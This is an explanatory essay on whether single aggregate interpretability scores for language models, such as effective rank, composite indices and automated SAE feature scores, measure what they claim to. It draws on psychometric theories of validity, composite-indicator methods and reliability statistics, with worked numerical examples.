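# Why single interpretability scores can mislead, and how to test what they measure

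## What these scores are and what makes a measurement valid

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. Researchers examine the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the intermediate values that the network computes as it processes an input. A language model computes tens of millions of these intermediate values for a single paragraph. Researchers often reduce them to one number and treat it as a measure of some property of the whole model, such as how much it can represent, how stable its representations are, or how far someone could control its behaviour from the inside. The arithmetic behind such a number is usually easy to check, but it is harder to establish whether the number measures the property. Psychologists, educational testers and physicists were working on questions of this kind long before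 language models existed.

### From a forward pass to one number

A forward pass is one run of a model over an input. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors, and the vectors at each stage are called hidden states, or activations. Inside each layer, components called attention heads compute how much information each token draws from itself and from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for each possible next token.

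A model might have 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In one forward pass over a 100-token passage, it computes about 13 million hidden-state values (32 × 100 × 4,096), about 10 million attention weights (32 × 32 × 100 × 100) and almost 13 million next-token probabilities. Nearly half of the attention weights are zero because tokens can't attend to later ones. All of these values are internal signals, as are the model's learned weights. An aggregate score is one number that combines internal signals over tokens, layers, prompts or components.

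In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) show how hidden states are usually reduced to a score. They stack the hidden states from one layer into a matrix with N rows, one per token or prompt, and D columns, one per dimension of the vector, and compute several scores from it. For "prompt entropy", the rows are the tokens of a single prompt, so the score rises when those tokens spread out widely. For "dataset entropy", they average the tokens of each prompt into one vector and use the prompts as rows. The two scores describe different things even though the layer and formula are the same. Another score, curvature, is the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next. Skean and colleagues used these scores to explain why hidden states from some middle layer beat those from the last layer on nearly all of 32 text-embedding tasks, by between 2 and 16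 per cent on average. They call what the scores describe "representation quality", which is a construct, meaning a property that nobody observes directly and that a score is supposed to measure.

### Scores of capacity, stability and control

Capacity scores count the directions that a model's hidden states use, on the idea that a model using more directions can represent more. The count starts from singular values. Every matrix has a set of them, one for each of several perpendicular directions, and each records how far the data extend along its direction. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero, but noise in real activations makes nearly all of them slightly positive, so researchers prefer softer counts. One is effective rank, which Skean and colleagues credit to Roy and Vetterli (2007). Divide each singular value σᵢ by the sum of them all to get a share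 pᵢ, then take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so k equal singular values give an effective rank of exactly k. The participation ratio does a similar job with the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If the researcher first subtracts the mean from each column, these eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values. For a matrix centered this way with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Their entropy is 1.011, so the effective rank is exp(1.011) = 2.75. The eigenvalues are proportional to 9, 4 and 1, so the participation ratio is (9 + 4 + 1)² / (81 + 16 + 1) = 196 / 98 = 2.00.

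| Singular values | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two counts agree at the extremes but differ in between, because squaring gives the largest direction more weight. Skean and colleagues use an entropy of the squared singular values with an adjustable order, α. For the values 3, 2 and 1, its exponential is 2.29 as α approaches 1 and 2.00 at α = 2, where it equals the participation ratio. The same small matrix therefore uses 2.75, 2.29 or 2.00 directions, depending on the formula. Neither count can exceed the number of rows in the matrix, and a small sample biases both. Even a perfect count would not establish capacity, since random noise also fills many directions.

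Stability scores measure how well a representation agrees with itself or with an earlier version of itself. To test the first kind, Skean and colleagues made two altered copies of each prompt, for example by swapping characters at random, and checked whether the copies' representations were close together compared with those of other prompts' copies. To test the second, a researcher can run the same prompts through a model before and after further training, compute the similarity between every pair of prompts in each version, and correlate the two lists of similarities. A low correlation suggests drift, a change in the internal representations. If training only rotated the whole space of hidden states, the pairwise similarities would stay the same, but a direct comparison of old and new vectors would suggest a large change.

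A control score predicts how well steering will work. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. A common way to find a direction is to collect hidden states from prompts where the model shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and from matching prompts where it does not, then subtract one group's average from the other's. The score might be based on how cleanly the two groups separate along that direction.

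Researchers usually defend all these kinds of scores with one of two statistics. A rank correlation measures how closely a score's ranking of models or prompts matches their ranking by some outcome. It is +1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits outcomes with only two values, such as whether steering succeeded. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

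### Reliability, validity and the measurand

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences and not from measurement noise. Validity concerns which property those differences reflect. If you weigh a hundred adults twice in one morning on a bathroom scale, the two sets of readings will agree almost perfectly, so the scale is highly reliable. The readings will also correlate with the adults' heights, at about .80 in the general population according to the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. But his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that it would be an abuse of language to say that the scale measures height. Similarly, an effective rank that comes out the same on every run could be a very consistent measure of prompt length.

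Metrologists, who study physical measurement, have terms for the parts of this problem. The third edition of their international vocabulary, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012), uses "measurand" for the quantity that someone intends to measure. An "influence quantity" does not affect the measurand but changes the relation between the instrument's reading and the result. When a machinist measures a steel rod with a micrometer, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity because the instrument expands as it warms. Prompt length is also an influence quantity when the measurand is a fixed property of a model. It is a confound too if it affects the outcome that the score should predict, for instance because the model answers long prompts less accurately. Both terms remain in the draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology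 (VIM)* (2026), which went to ballot in April 2026.

The metrologists' term "definitional uncertainty" also applies to internal scores. NPL India's glossary defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. For the rod it is tiny, and a machinist can reduce it further by stating the rod's temperature and the two points between which the length is measured. "Capacity" has no such specification, so two researchers could compute effective rank on the same activations to ten decimal places and still mean different things by "capacity". Metrologists have also encountered this problem. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) report that a workshop on AI in November 2025 ended with a call for terminology that people in both fields would recognise.

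### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists had to measure attributes without agreed definitions, such as anxiety, early on. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of this problem. It defines a construct as an attribute that the investigator postulates in people and assumes is reflected in test performance. Construct validation is necessary whenever no single outcome or defined body of content is good enough to define the attribute.

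Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, that figure needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and vocational aims. A theory of anxiety would predict the positive correlations, and the negligible ones count against the ambition explanation. These were later called convergent and discriminant evidence, respectively.

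Cronbach and Meehl call the theory behind such predictions a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws. The laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs, and at least some must involve observables. Defining a construct means stating the laws in which it occurs. People can come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. They first trusted the mercury thermometer because its readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted it more than that sense because its readings were more regular and physical theory explained them.

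On this view validity comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough limits on it. If a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the definition of creativity excludes, then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does draw on creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, so that share lies between 36 and 84 per cent. The same calculation applies to internal scores. If effective rank correlated .90 with the logarithm of model size across a set of models, and "capacity" meant something other than size, at least 81 per cent of the reliable variance in effective rank would be irrelevant to capacity.

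Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity is therefore a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. Messick names two main threats to it. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment leaves out important parts of the construct, as a capacity score from a single layer might. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct systematically affects the scores, as when a history exam written in difficult prose penalises poor readers. Messick also counts the social consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, since an unintended harm may come from one of these two faults.

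Michael Kane refined Messick's approach into a working procedure. The tester writes out each inference from the raw responses to the interpretation and then to the use, lists the assumptions behind each one, and checks whether the chain is complete and its steps plausible. For an internal score, the chain might run from the hidden states on 500 prompts to an effective rank, then to the model's general capacity, and then to a decision to fine-tune this model rather than another. The second step assumes, among other things, that the 500 prompts represent the inputs the model will receive. According to Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, the *Standards* of the American professional testing bodies also join interpretation and use, defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use.

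Borsboom thinks most of this literature answers the wrong question. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. They treat validity as a yes-or-no matter and assign everything else to validation, the activity of finding out whether these two conditions hold.

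His dissertation gives several arguments against basing validity on correlation. In the social sciences nearly everything correlates with nearly everything, so by that standard every test would be slightly valid for almost any attribute. The loudness of thunder probably correlates perfectly with the intensity of lightning, because both depend on the strength and distance of the same discharge, but measuring one is not measuring the other. Correlation also depends on the sample. Among rods of equal length, a metre stick's readings don't correlate with length, even though the stick works. Similarly, a flawless capacity score would look useless if it were tested on ten models of equal capacity.

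Borsboom objects that psychology's nomological networks are too thin to single out any one attribute. Many attributes besides intelligence are associated with more general knowledge and less crime, so the description "whatever has these relations" does not identify intelligence.

### Which account suits language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) applies this dispute to AI benchmarks and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. His objection to the causal account is that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Interpretability researchers might one day find such an attribute, but their findings so far mostly concern narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden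 Gate Bridge or the procedure for addition. He also objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend an inference from a score but offer little help in working out what the construct is, which is what people dispute when they talk about reasoning in machines.

Freiesleben would have researchers draw the network before they build any benchmark. He starts from a standard theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. The theory also holds that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check whether the correlations across many models match the theory. If they do not match, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

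Freiesleben also replies to Borsboom that thin networks are a failing of psychological practice, where testing the same people on dozens of constructs is slow and expensive. Running more benchmarks on the same models is cheap. He adds that if real causal structures exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for validity.

Borsboom could accept that correlation is necessary for validity, since his claim was that it is not sufficient. The reply about cheap benchmarks is also weaker than it looks. Larger models with more training data tend to do better on most tests at once so, as in Borsboom's example of thunder and lightning, many tests are likely to correlate positively across language models whatever each one measures.

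Messick and Kane's side could instead answer that a nomological network cannot settle how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how someone intends to use the score. A rough capacity score may be good enough for choosing which layer to study next but far too weak for certifying a model as safe. These positions are closer than their labels suggest. Messick treats consequences as part of the nomological network, Kane accepts that theoretical constructs need such a network, and Freiesleben concedes that his account will need Kane's tools once benchmark scores carry legal or ethical weight.

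Freiesleben wrote about benchmarks, which record behaviour. The case for Borsboom's account is stronger for scores taken from inside a model, because researchers can intervene on the model. They can train copies of a network with fewer usable dimensions or delete a direction from its hidden states, whereas psychologists can't intervene on a person's intelligence in any comparable way. Borsboom's second condition requires changes in the attribute to cause changes in the score, so if effective rank measures capacity, restricting a model's capacity by some independent means should lower its effective rank. Changing the activations to lower effective rank and checking whether performance also falls tests a different claim, that the geometry affects behaviour. That claim could be true even if the score doesn't measure capacity.

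## Stating the claim and taking the single number apart

Before testing a score, a researcher should write down the claim that rests on it, specifying the property, the models, the inputs and the decision. "Model A has high capacity" leaves out the inputs and the decision. A testable version is "On English questions of 50 to 200 tokens, model A's hidden states have more usable capacity than model B's, so we should fine-tune A." With the claim stated this way, a critic can object to any step in the chain of inferences that Kane asks testers to write out.

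Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, ask evaluators to settle first whether a claim concerns a construct, such as capacity, or a criterion, which is an outcome that someone can measure directly. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it is from what was measured. In their hypothetical example, a system's accuracy on International Math Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability.

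A single effective rank can carry at least three claims, each reaching further beyond the data.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A's layer-16 hidden states on these 500 prompts have an effective rank of 212 | The activations, formula and code, so that someone else can get the same number |
| Model A has more capacity than model B | A gap that repeats on new prompts, that size or text length does not explain, and that other evidence of capacity supports |
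| Model A will lose less accuracy than model B after fine-tuning | Accuracy losses, measured separately, in models that played no part in choosing the score |

The third claim could be true even if the second is false. A claim that raising effective rank would improve a model is stronger still, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that correlations alone can't support it. If hidden states at some layer predict whether a model refuses a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. To say that the layer affects refusal, they have to change the layer and check whether refusals change.

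Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of wording in 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5 per cent of 185 claims, a reader could take the language to mean more than the method supports, for instance when a paper reports a correlation as something the model "encodes". A language model did the initial coding and interpreted such words literally. Excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrasing lowers the figure to 47.0 per cent. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading either figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

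### The choices inside an aggregate

The written claim should also specify how to compute the score. The researcher has to choose a layer (or take the highest value over all layers, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score), a way to combine tokens, and a set of prompts. If the score has several components, the researcher also has to put them on a common scale, weight them, and add or multiply them. With 32 layers, two ways of combining tokens, three prompt sets, three scales, three weightings, and a choice between sum and product, there are 3,456 ways to compute the score.

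Combining the tokens' vectors into one is called pooling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the two simplest rules. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state, and mean pooling averages the hidden states over all positions. The choice of rule can affect a ranking. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) ranks languages by how reliable concept directions are in models' hidden states. English came ahead of Hausa, and Hausa ahead of Yoruba, in all 77 valid comparisons with last-token pooling but in only 56 of 65 with mean pooling. The choice of layer was also sensitive to a cutoff. The study accepted a layer only if a measure of overlap with text length stayed below 0.15, and trying cutoffs from 0.10 to 0.25 changed the selected layer, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of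 24 combinations.

Normalisation puts components on a common scale. It is needed because effective rank may run into the hundreds, while a steering success rate lies between 0 and 1. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) collects methods that economists and statisticians have used for decades to handle this problem when ranking countries. A z-score subtracts the average of the group of models being compared and divides by the group's standard deviation. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value in the group to 0 and the highest to 1. Both depend on which models are in the group, and both can turn tiny differences into large ones if the raw values are close together.

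Equal weights are also a choice, as the handbook points out, and they can hide double counting. A composite with equal weights on effective rank, participation ratio, stability and control gives half its weight to counting directions, because the first two measures both do that. The handbook's example is a United Nations index of technological achievement, which it recomputes for 23 countries. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights, fourth when experts divide a budget of points among the indicators, and sixth when each country gets the weights that favour it most. It ranks second when the weights come from comparing indicators in pairs, which in this case puts 46 per cent of the weight on technology exports and university enrolment.

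### How a strong component hides a weak one

Suppose a researcher scores two models from 0 to 1 on capacity, stability and control. The last column shows each model's geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of its three scores.

| Model | Capacity | Stability | Control | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on control | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.525 | 0.524 |
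| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Model A wins when the three components have equal weights but loses if control counts for half. If the other two components split the remaining weight equally, the order changes once control's weight passes 38 per cent, only five points above its equal share.

The equal-weight average also hides that model A is hard to control, because high capacity and stability make up for it. The OECD handbook calls this compensation. In its example, one country has scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four scores of 6. Their sums are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. A geometric mean therefore limits compensation but does not eliminate it. It also requires positive scores, so it does not work with z-scores, about half of which are usually negative. If the decision requires a model that someone can steer, it is simpler to set a minimum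 for control, say 0.5, and reject model A before computing any average.

### A weighted interpretability score from 2020

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, built a composite for a simpler kind of machine learning, in which a model is a list of if-then rules. Their score is

interpretability = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity,

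where the weights add up to 1. Predictivity is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a naive guess, such as always predicting the average. For stability, they train the algorithm on two separate samples and compute the overlap between the two rule lists, with 1 meaning identical lists. Simplicity is the total length of the rules in the simplest model in the comparison, divided by the total length in the model being scored. They gave each component a weight of one third and left the best choice of weights to future work.

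They also published all three components, so anyone can try other weights. The table below shows the averages for their "Machine" dataset, which concerns computer hardware performance. The last column is new and gives predictivity half the weight.

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Equal weights | Half on predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
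| NodeHarvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

SIRUS scores highest with equal weights even though it predicts worst, and scores lowest when predictivity gets half the weight. The scores are closer on this dataset than on the other five regression datasets, and SIRUS wins comfortably on some of those.

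Margot and Luta state that the score makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared. This is because the simplicity term measures each algorithm against the simplest one in the set. If they had left out the Covering Algorithm, SIRUS would have been the simplest, and every remaining simplicity value would have roughly quadrupled. The regression tree would then have scored about 0.66 and NodeHarvest about 0.60, reversing their order even though neither model had changed.

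### A composite index for GPT-2-medium

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, took their composite from neuroscience, where researchers use similar measures to tell waking brains from unconscious ones. They applied it to GPT-2-medium, a small language model with 24 layers (blocks). In each trial, the model generated 256 tokens, and at each token they recorded 32 numbers from the hidden state in each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gave 128 series.

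The first component, integration, measures how long fluctuations in a series persist. Their method adds up the series step by step, cuts the running total into windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and measures how far it strays from a straight line in each window. The rate at which this distance grows with window size is the Hurst exponent, H. A value of 0.5 means no long-range correlation. Ugail and Howard then convert H into a score that peaks at 0.7, a typical value for waking brains:

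tuned integration = exp[−(H − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²)]

The second component, metastability, concerns synchrony. They filter each series to keep slow waves of about 7 to 20 tokens, and at each token compute how closely the 128 waves are in step, from 0 to 1. Metastability is the standard deviation of this value over the 256 tokens. After converting both components to z-scores across all 75 trials, they average them:

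Ψ′ = 0.5 × (z-score of tuned integration) + 0.5 × (z-score of metastability)

Ugail and Howard ran 15 trials in each of five conditions. In three of them, the model answered reasoning prompts, repeated a phrase, or answered the reasoning prompts with very random sampling. In the other two, it answered the reasoning prompts after the researchers had damaged its top four blocks, either by removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each block or by adding noise to the weights.

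| Condition | H | Tuned integration | Metastability | Ψ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 |
| Noise in weights | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Random sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 |

Reasoning has the highest Ψ′, but only its lead over random sampling remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ugail and Howard also report a t statistic of 2.48 for the comparison between reasoning and repetition, but the means and standard errors in their table imply about 7.9.

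The model with missing heads and the intact model have nearly the same integration, at 0.987 and 0.986. The gap between their Ψ′ scores therefore comes entirely from metastability, where a raw difference of about 0.002 amounts to half a standard deviation. Ugail and Howard attribute the low score for repetition mainly to metastability, but the model with missing heads has the same metastability to three decimals and a Ψ′ of 0.167, so most of the gap between those two scores must come from integration.

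Even the integration component is hard to interpret. The average H under random sampling, 0.691, is closer to the target of 0.7 than the average for reasoning, 0.721. A trial with H at those averages would score 0.998 for random sampling and 0.990 for reasoning. Random sampling still scored lower because its H varied more from trial to trial, which is different from having too little or too much long-range correlation.

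The models' ranking also depends on which blocks are used. With only blocks 1 and 4, the model with missing heads scores 0.444 and the intact model 0.196. Ugail and Howard describe blocks 7 and 10 as late, but both are in the first half of the network, and the damage was in blocks 20 to 23. Each block passes its output upward, so this damage can affect the recorded blocks only through the tokens the model generates and then takes as input. The difference in scores between the damaged and intact models must therefore come from the text they generated or from chance. Ugail and Howard also suggest altered text as a plausible explanation.

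Ugail and Howard checked whether Ψ′ was robust to changes in blocks, channels and random seeds, but not to changes in its weights. For their earlier index of brain states, in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025), they did vary the weights, but only by 0.1 in either direction. That index had a third component, which they dropped for GPT-2-medium because related measures were too noisy over 256 tokens. Ψ′ describes these recordings but does not yet predict anything, because they did not compare it with task performance.

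### Publishing the components and rerunning the ranking

Readers can take both composites apart only because their inventors published the components. Publishing components should be standard practice, but it does not show how much the other choices affect the result. To find out, a researcher can list every defensible option at each step and rerun the whole analysis for every combination. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis.

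*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in circuit discovery, a family of methods for finding the small set of connections inside a model that carries out a task. The choices included the evaluation metric, the prompts and the method of disabling connections, and all the options came from published software. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a plain statement about which layers mattered and how many components were involved.

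Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) credited a large circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5 per cent) credited a small one in the late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits, so the circuits carried some information. Mahale tested only one model on one task, and more than half of the combinations that produced a statement used the same metric.

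Mahale proposes that researchers declare the options in advance, cite a source for each, and report what share of the combinations supports the most common conclusion. The same procedure works for the invented models A and B, where varying the three weights in steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible weightings. With a weighted average, model A scores higher under 40 of them, model B under 25, and one is a tie. With a weighted geometric mean, model A scores higher under 30 and model B under 36. These shares aren't probabilities, because some of the weightings ignore a component and few people would defend them. But they show that the order depends on how much control matters and whether capacity can make up for a lack of it. Measuring the two models further can't settle either question, so the researcher has to answer both based on the decision named in the written claim.

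## Checking that the score repeats

Once researchers have settled on the formula, they can recompute the score under conditions that shouldn't affect it, such as a new sample of the same kind of prompts, and see how much it changes. If the score differs as much between two samples of prompts as between two models, the difference between the models could be noise.

### True score and error

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, treats every observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E. The true score is the average over endless repetitions of the measurement, and the error is whatever makes one particular measurement differ from that average. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up, so reliability can be written as a ratio:

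reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

Suppose effective rank has a true variance of 300 across a varied set of models, and the choice of prompts adds an error variance of 100. The reliability is 300/400, or 0.75. Among more similar models, with a true variance of 50 and the same error variance, the reliability is only 50/150, or 0.33. A researcher therefore can't assume that a reliability coefficient from one group of models applies to another.

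Because nobody observes T directly, researchers estimate reliability from repeated measurements, usually with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The derivation in Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen's *Intraclass correlation* (2019) starts from two quantities. Take a group of models, each scored k times. The between-model mean square (MSB) is k times the variance of the models' average scores. The within-model mean square (MSW) is the average variance of a model's k scores around its own average. MSW estimates the error variance, and MSB estimates the error variance plus k times the true variance. Solving for the two variances gives the simplest form of the coefficient, the one-way ICC:

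ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

For example, three models score 10, 16 and 22 on one sample of prompts and 14, 20 and 26 on another. MSB is 72 and MSW is 8, so the ICC is 64/80, or 0.80. If the scores on the second sample were 30, 36 and 42 instead, MSB would still be 72, but MSW would be 200 and the ICC would be −0.47. Yet in both cases, the models are in the same order on the two samples, with the same gaps between their scores.

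Liljequist and colleagues conclude that the one-way ICC is misleading when a whole round of measurement shifts up or down like this. The absolute-agreement ICC counts the shift as error and is 0.82 and 0.15 in the two cases, while the consistency ICC ignores it and is 1.00 in both. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of ICC and ask researchers to specify which one they used.

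### Splitting the error among its sources

Researchers cannot work out what to fix from a single error term. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error into parts for prompts, random seeds, text corpora, judges and anything else that could reasonably have been different. What belongs on this list depends on the written claim. If the claim concerns English questions of 50 to 200 tokens, testing another sample of such questions counts as repeating the measurement, but testing a sample of computer code does not.

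Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination, which makes 7,200 grades. These are the parts of the variance that affect how the texts rank:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between texts | 1.089 |
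| Wordings rank the texts differently | 0.052 |
| Models rank the texts differently | 0.154 |
| Particular pairings of wording and model rank them differently | 0.072 |
| Runs differ, plus unexplained error | 0.108 |

Repeated runs with the same wording and model agree very well, at about 0.93. But the quirks of that wording and model recur in every run, so this figure includes them as part of the true score. If we count them as error instead, the reliability of a single grade is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. Running the same combination five times raises it only to 0.78, while using two wordings with each of two models, for four grades in total, raises it to 0.88.

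These shares can change a lot with the data. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) splits the variance in real grades given by language models. For translation, it attributes 32.5 per cent of the variance to the language and 0.6 per cent to the judge model. Without one dataset in which translation quality varied between languages, the language's share falls to 3.0 per cent, the judge's rises to 4.8 per cent, and the interaction between judge and prompting strategy accounts for 11.4 per cent.

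### How well automated interpretability scores repeat

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each of another model's activation vectors as a combination of a few directions from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so in automated interpretability one language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they share. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Researchers compare SAE designs by how accurate these predictions are.

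To find out how well the scores repeat, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested SAEs for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small model, and layer 16 of Apertus-8B, which is about fifty times larger. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and computed four scores for each:

- Simulation is the correlation between the scorer's predicted activations and the real ones.
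- Detection is the AUROC for telling texts that activate the feature from random texts that don't.
- Fuzzing is the AUROC for telling correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones.
- Purity measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that express the described concept, according to the scorer.

They then changed one part of the procedure at a time. For the corpus experiment, they varied the evaluation texts, not the model's training data, and produced new descriptions and scores from each of four collections: the Pile (mixed text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For the draw experiment, they used only the Pile. They picked 10 texts at random from the 100 that activated a feature most, repeated this five times, and produced a new description and score for each draw. For the explainer experiment, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini described each feature from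 the same 10 texts. For the paraphrase experiment, Gemini Flash reworded each description three times, and the scorer graded the original and the three rewordings on the same texts. Gemini Flash was the scorer in all four experiments.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (4) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
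| Draw (5) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase (4 versions) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording the description has little effect on simulation and detection scores, but all sixteen values for corpus and draw are below 0.5. One Pythia-160M feature received almost the same description about algebraic equations and variables in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. This variation must come mostly from the texts used for scoring.

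A low value in the corpus row may reflect a feature that is specific to one kind of text, rather than noise. However, van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general enough to make that explanation unlikely.

The draw row has a different problem. It uses the one-way ICC, which falls when scores shift between draws, and some draws produced higher scores overall. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. The draws ranked in the same order on Apertus-8B, from an average of 0.46 in the third to −0.13 in the fifth. Two unrelated models are unlikely to share this order by chance, so something in the setup of each draw probably moved all the scores together. A rough correction for these shifts, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation from −0.02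 to about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus-8B. Both are still very low. The rankings also agree poorly, since the top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as random picks would.

Fuzzing has a low ICC in every row, partly because the features differ so little in their true fuzzing scores that even small errors make a score unreliable. Its average on Pythia-160M was between 0.53 and 0.57 in every condition, barely better than guessing.

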